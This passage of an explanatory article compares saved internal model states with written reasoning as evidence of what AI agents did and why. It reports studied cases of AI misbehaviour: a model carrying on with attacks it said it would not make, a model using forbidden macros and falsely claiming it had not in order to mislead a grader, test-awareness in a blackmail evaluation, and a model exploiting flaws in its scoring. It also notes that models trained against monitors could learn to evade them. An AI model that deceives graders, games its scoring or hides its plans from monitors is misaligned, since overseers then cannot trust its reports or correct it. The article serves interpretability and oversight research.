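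For the internal research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. That comparison makes the result a little more convincing, although ten answers are very few.

Anthropic considers this evidence weak. It trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those. The tools also relied on the plan log here. Anthropic found the 234 actions by searching for what Mythos 5 had written about a simulation, and the finding was that those words didn't match the internal states. Without the written text, the investigators would have had only unreliable descriptions and no obvious place to start.

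### Text and states for a later reader

| Question | Written plan | Internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Anyone who has the transcript | People with a tool made for that model |
| What has to survive? | The text | A reading tool and either the states or the means to recompute them; usually the weights too |
| How can someone check a reading? | Reread the text, compare it with the actions, and resample | Compare several tools, or change a state and see what the model does |
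| Can an outsider do it without the developer? | Yes, except for resampling a closed model | Generally only if the weights are public |
| Can the company remove private details? | Yes, though some will slip through | Not reliably |

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. A file of that run's internal states would have been almost useless to them, because the same numbers mean different things in different models. The researchers released their code and some finished NLAs for popular open models, so outsiders can study those models independently, but they would need the developer's help to study Claude or GPT models.

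It is possible but laborious to check whether a description of a saved state is accurate. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, and the NLA's description of its state suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into states and used the difference to alter the model's own state. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme before writing it. But the alteration worked only about half the time, and an investigator would need to run the original model to repeat this kind of test.

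Saving internal states instead of a written plan doesn't avoid privacy law either. NLA descriptions can quote text from the model's context and reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation. A company can't remove a name from a saved state the way it could from a transcript, because the state's 8,192 numbers jointly represent many things.

Reading the states can also miss what is obvious in the text. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. NLAs detected that suspicion less often than reading the responses did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even tokens right next to the written suspicion had NLA descriptions that didn't mention it.

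### Old states and future tools

The case for saving states anyway is that they may contain information the agent left out of its written plan. If an agent omitted its motive, later investigators may get better at guessing it from the text, but they might be able to find it in the saved states as tools for reading them improve. Police kept blood samples for years before DNA testing existed, and later used some of them to solve cases that they could not solve from written statements.

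There are early examples of this with AI models. Anthropic examined a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The written output gave no reason, but the NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. In ten of 16 sets of tests, NLAs found signs in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote down such a suspicion. These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test, but the signs became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as they should if they reflect suspicion.

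Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA may give an honest description of a dishonest model, because its training rewards completeness. Pachocki hopes to combine monitoring of written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. But if developers train models against these tools, the models could learn to plan in ways the tools miss, as they could with written reasoning.

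Saved states would probably remain useful after today's tools for reading them are replaced, but not if the model is lost. Building a better tool in 2030 means running the 2026 model on large amounts of text to learn what its states represent. A developer that wants to keep this option should therefore preserve the weights first, then the inputs, and save the states only for its riskiest runs or for models that take their own states back as input. As long as a model still writes its reasoning, keeping that text too requires almost no extra storage.

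Developers could test how well saved states replace written reasoning before they have to depend on them. They could take runs where the cause is already known, give one team the written reasoning and another only the states and actions, and compare the teams' explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on the model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. AI investigators equipped with an NLA identified the hidden motive without seeing any training data. But that model answered in ordinary text and the investigators could question it as often as they liked, so a finished run by an agent with a latent plan would be a harder test.
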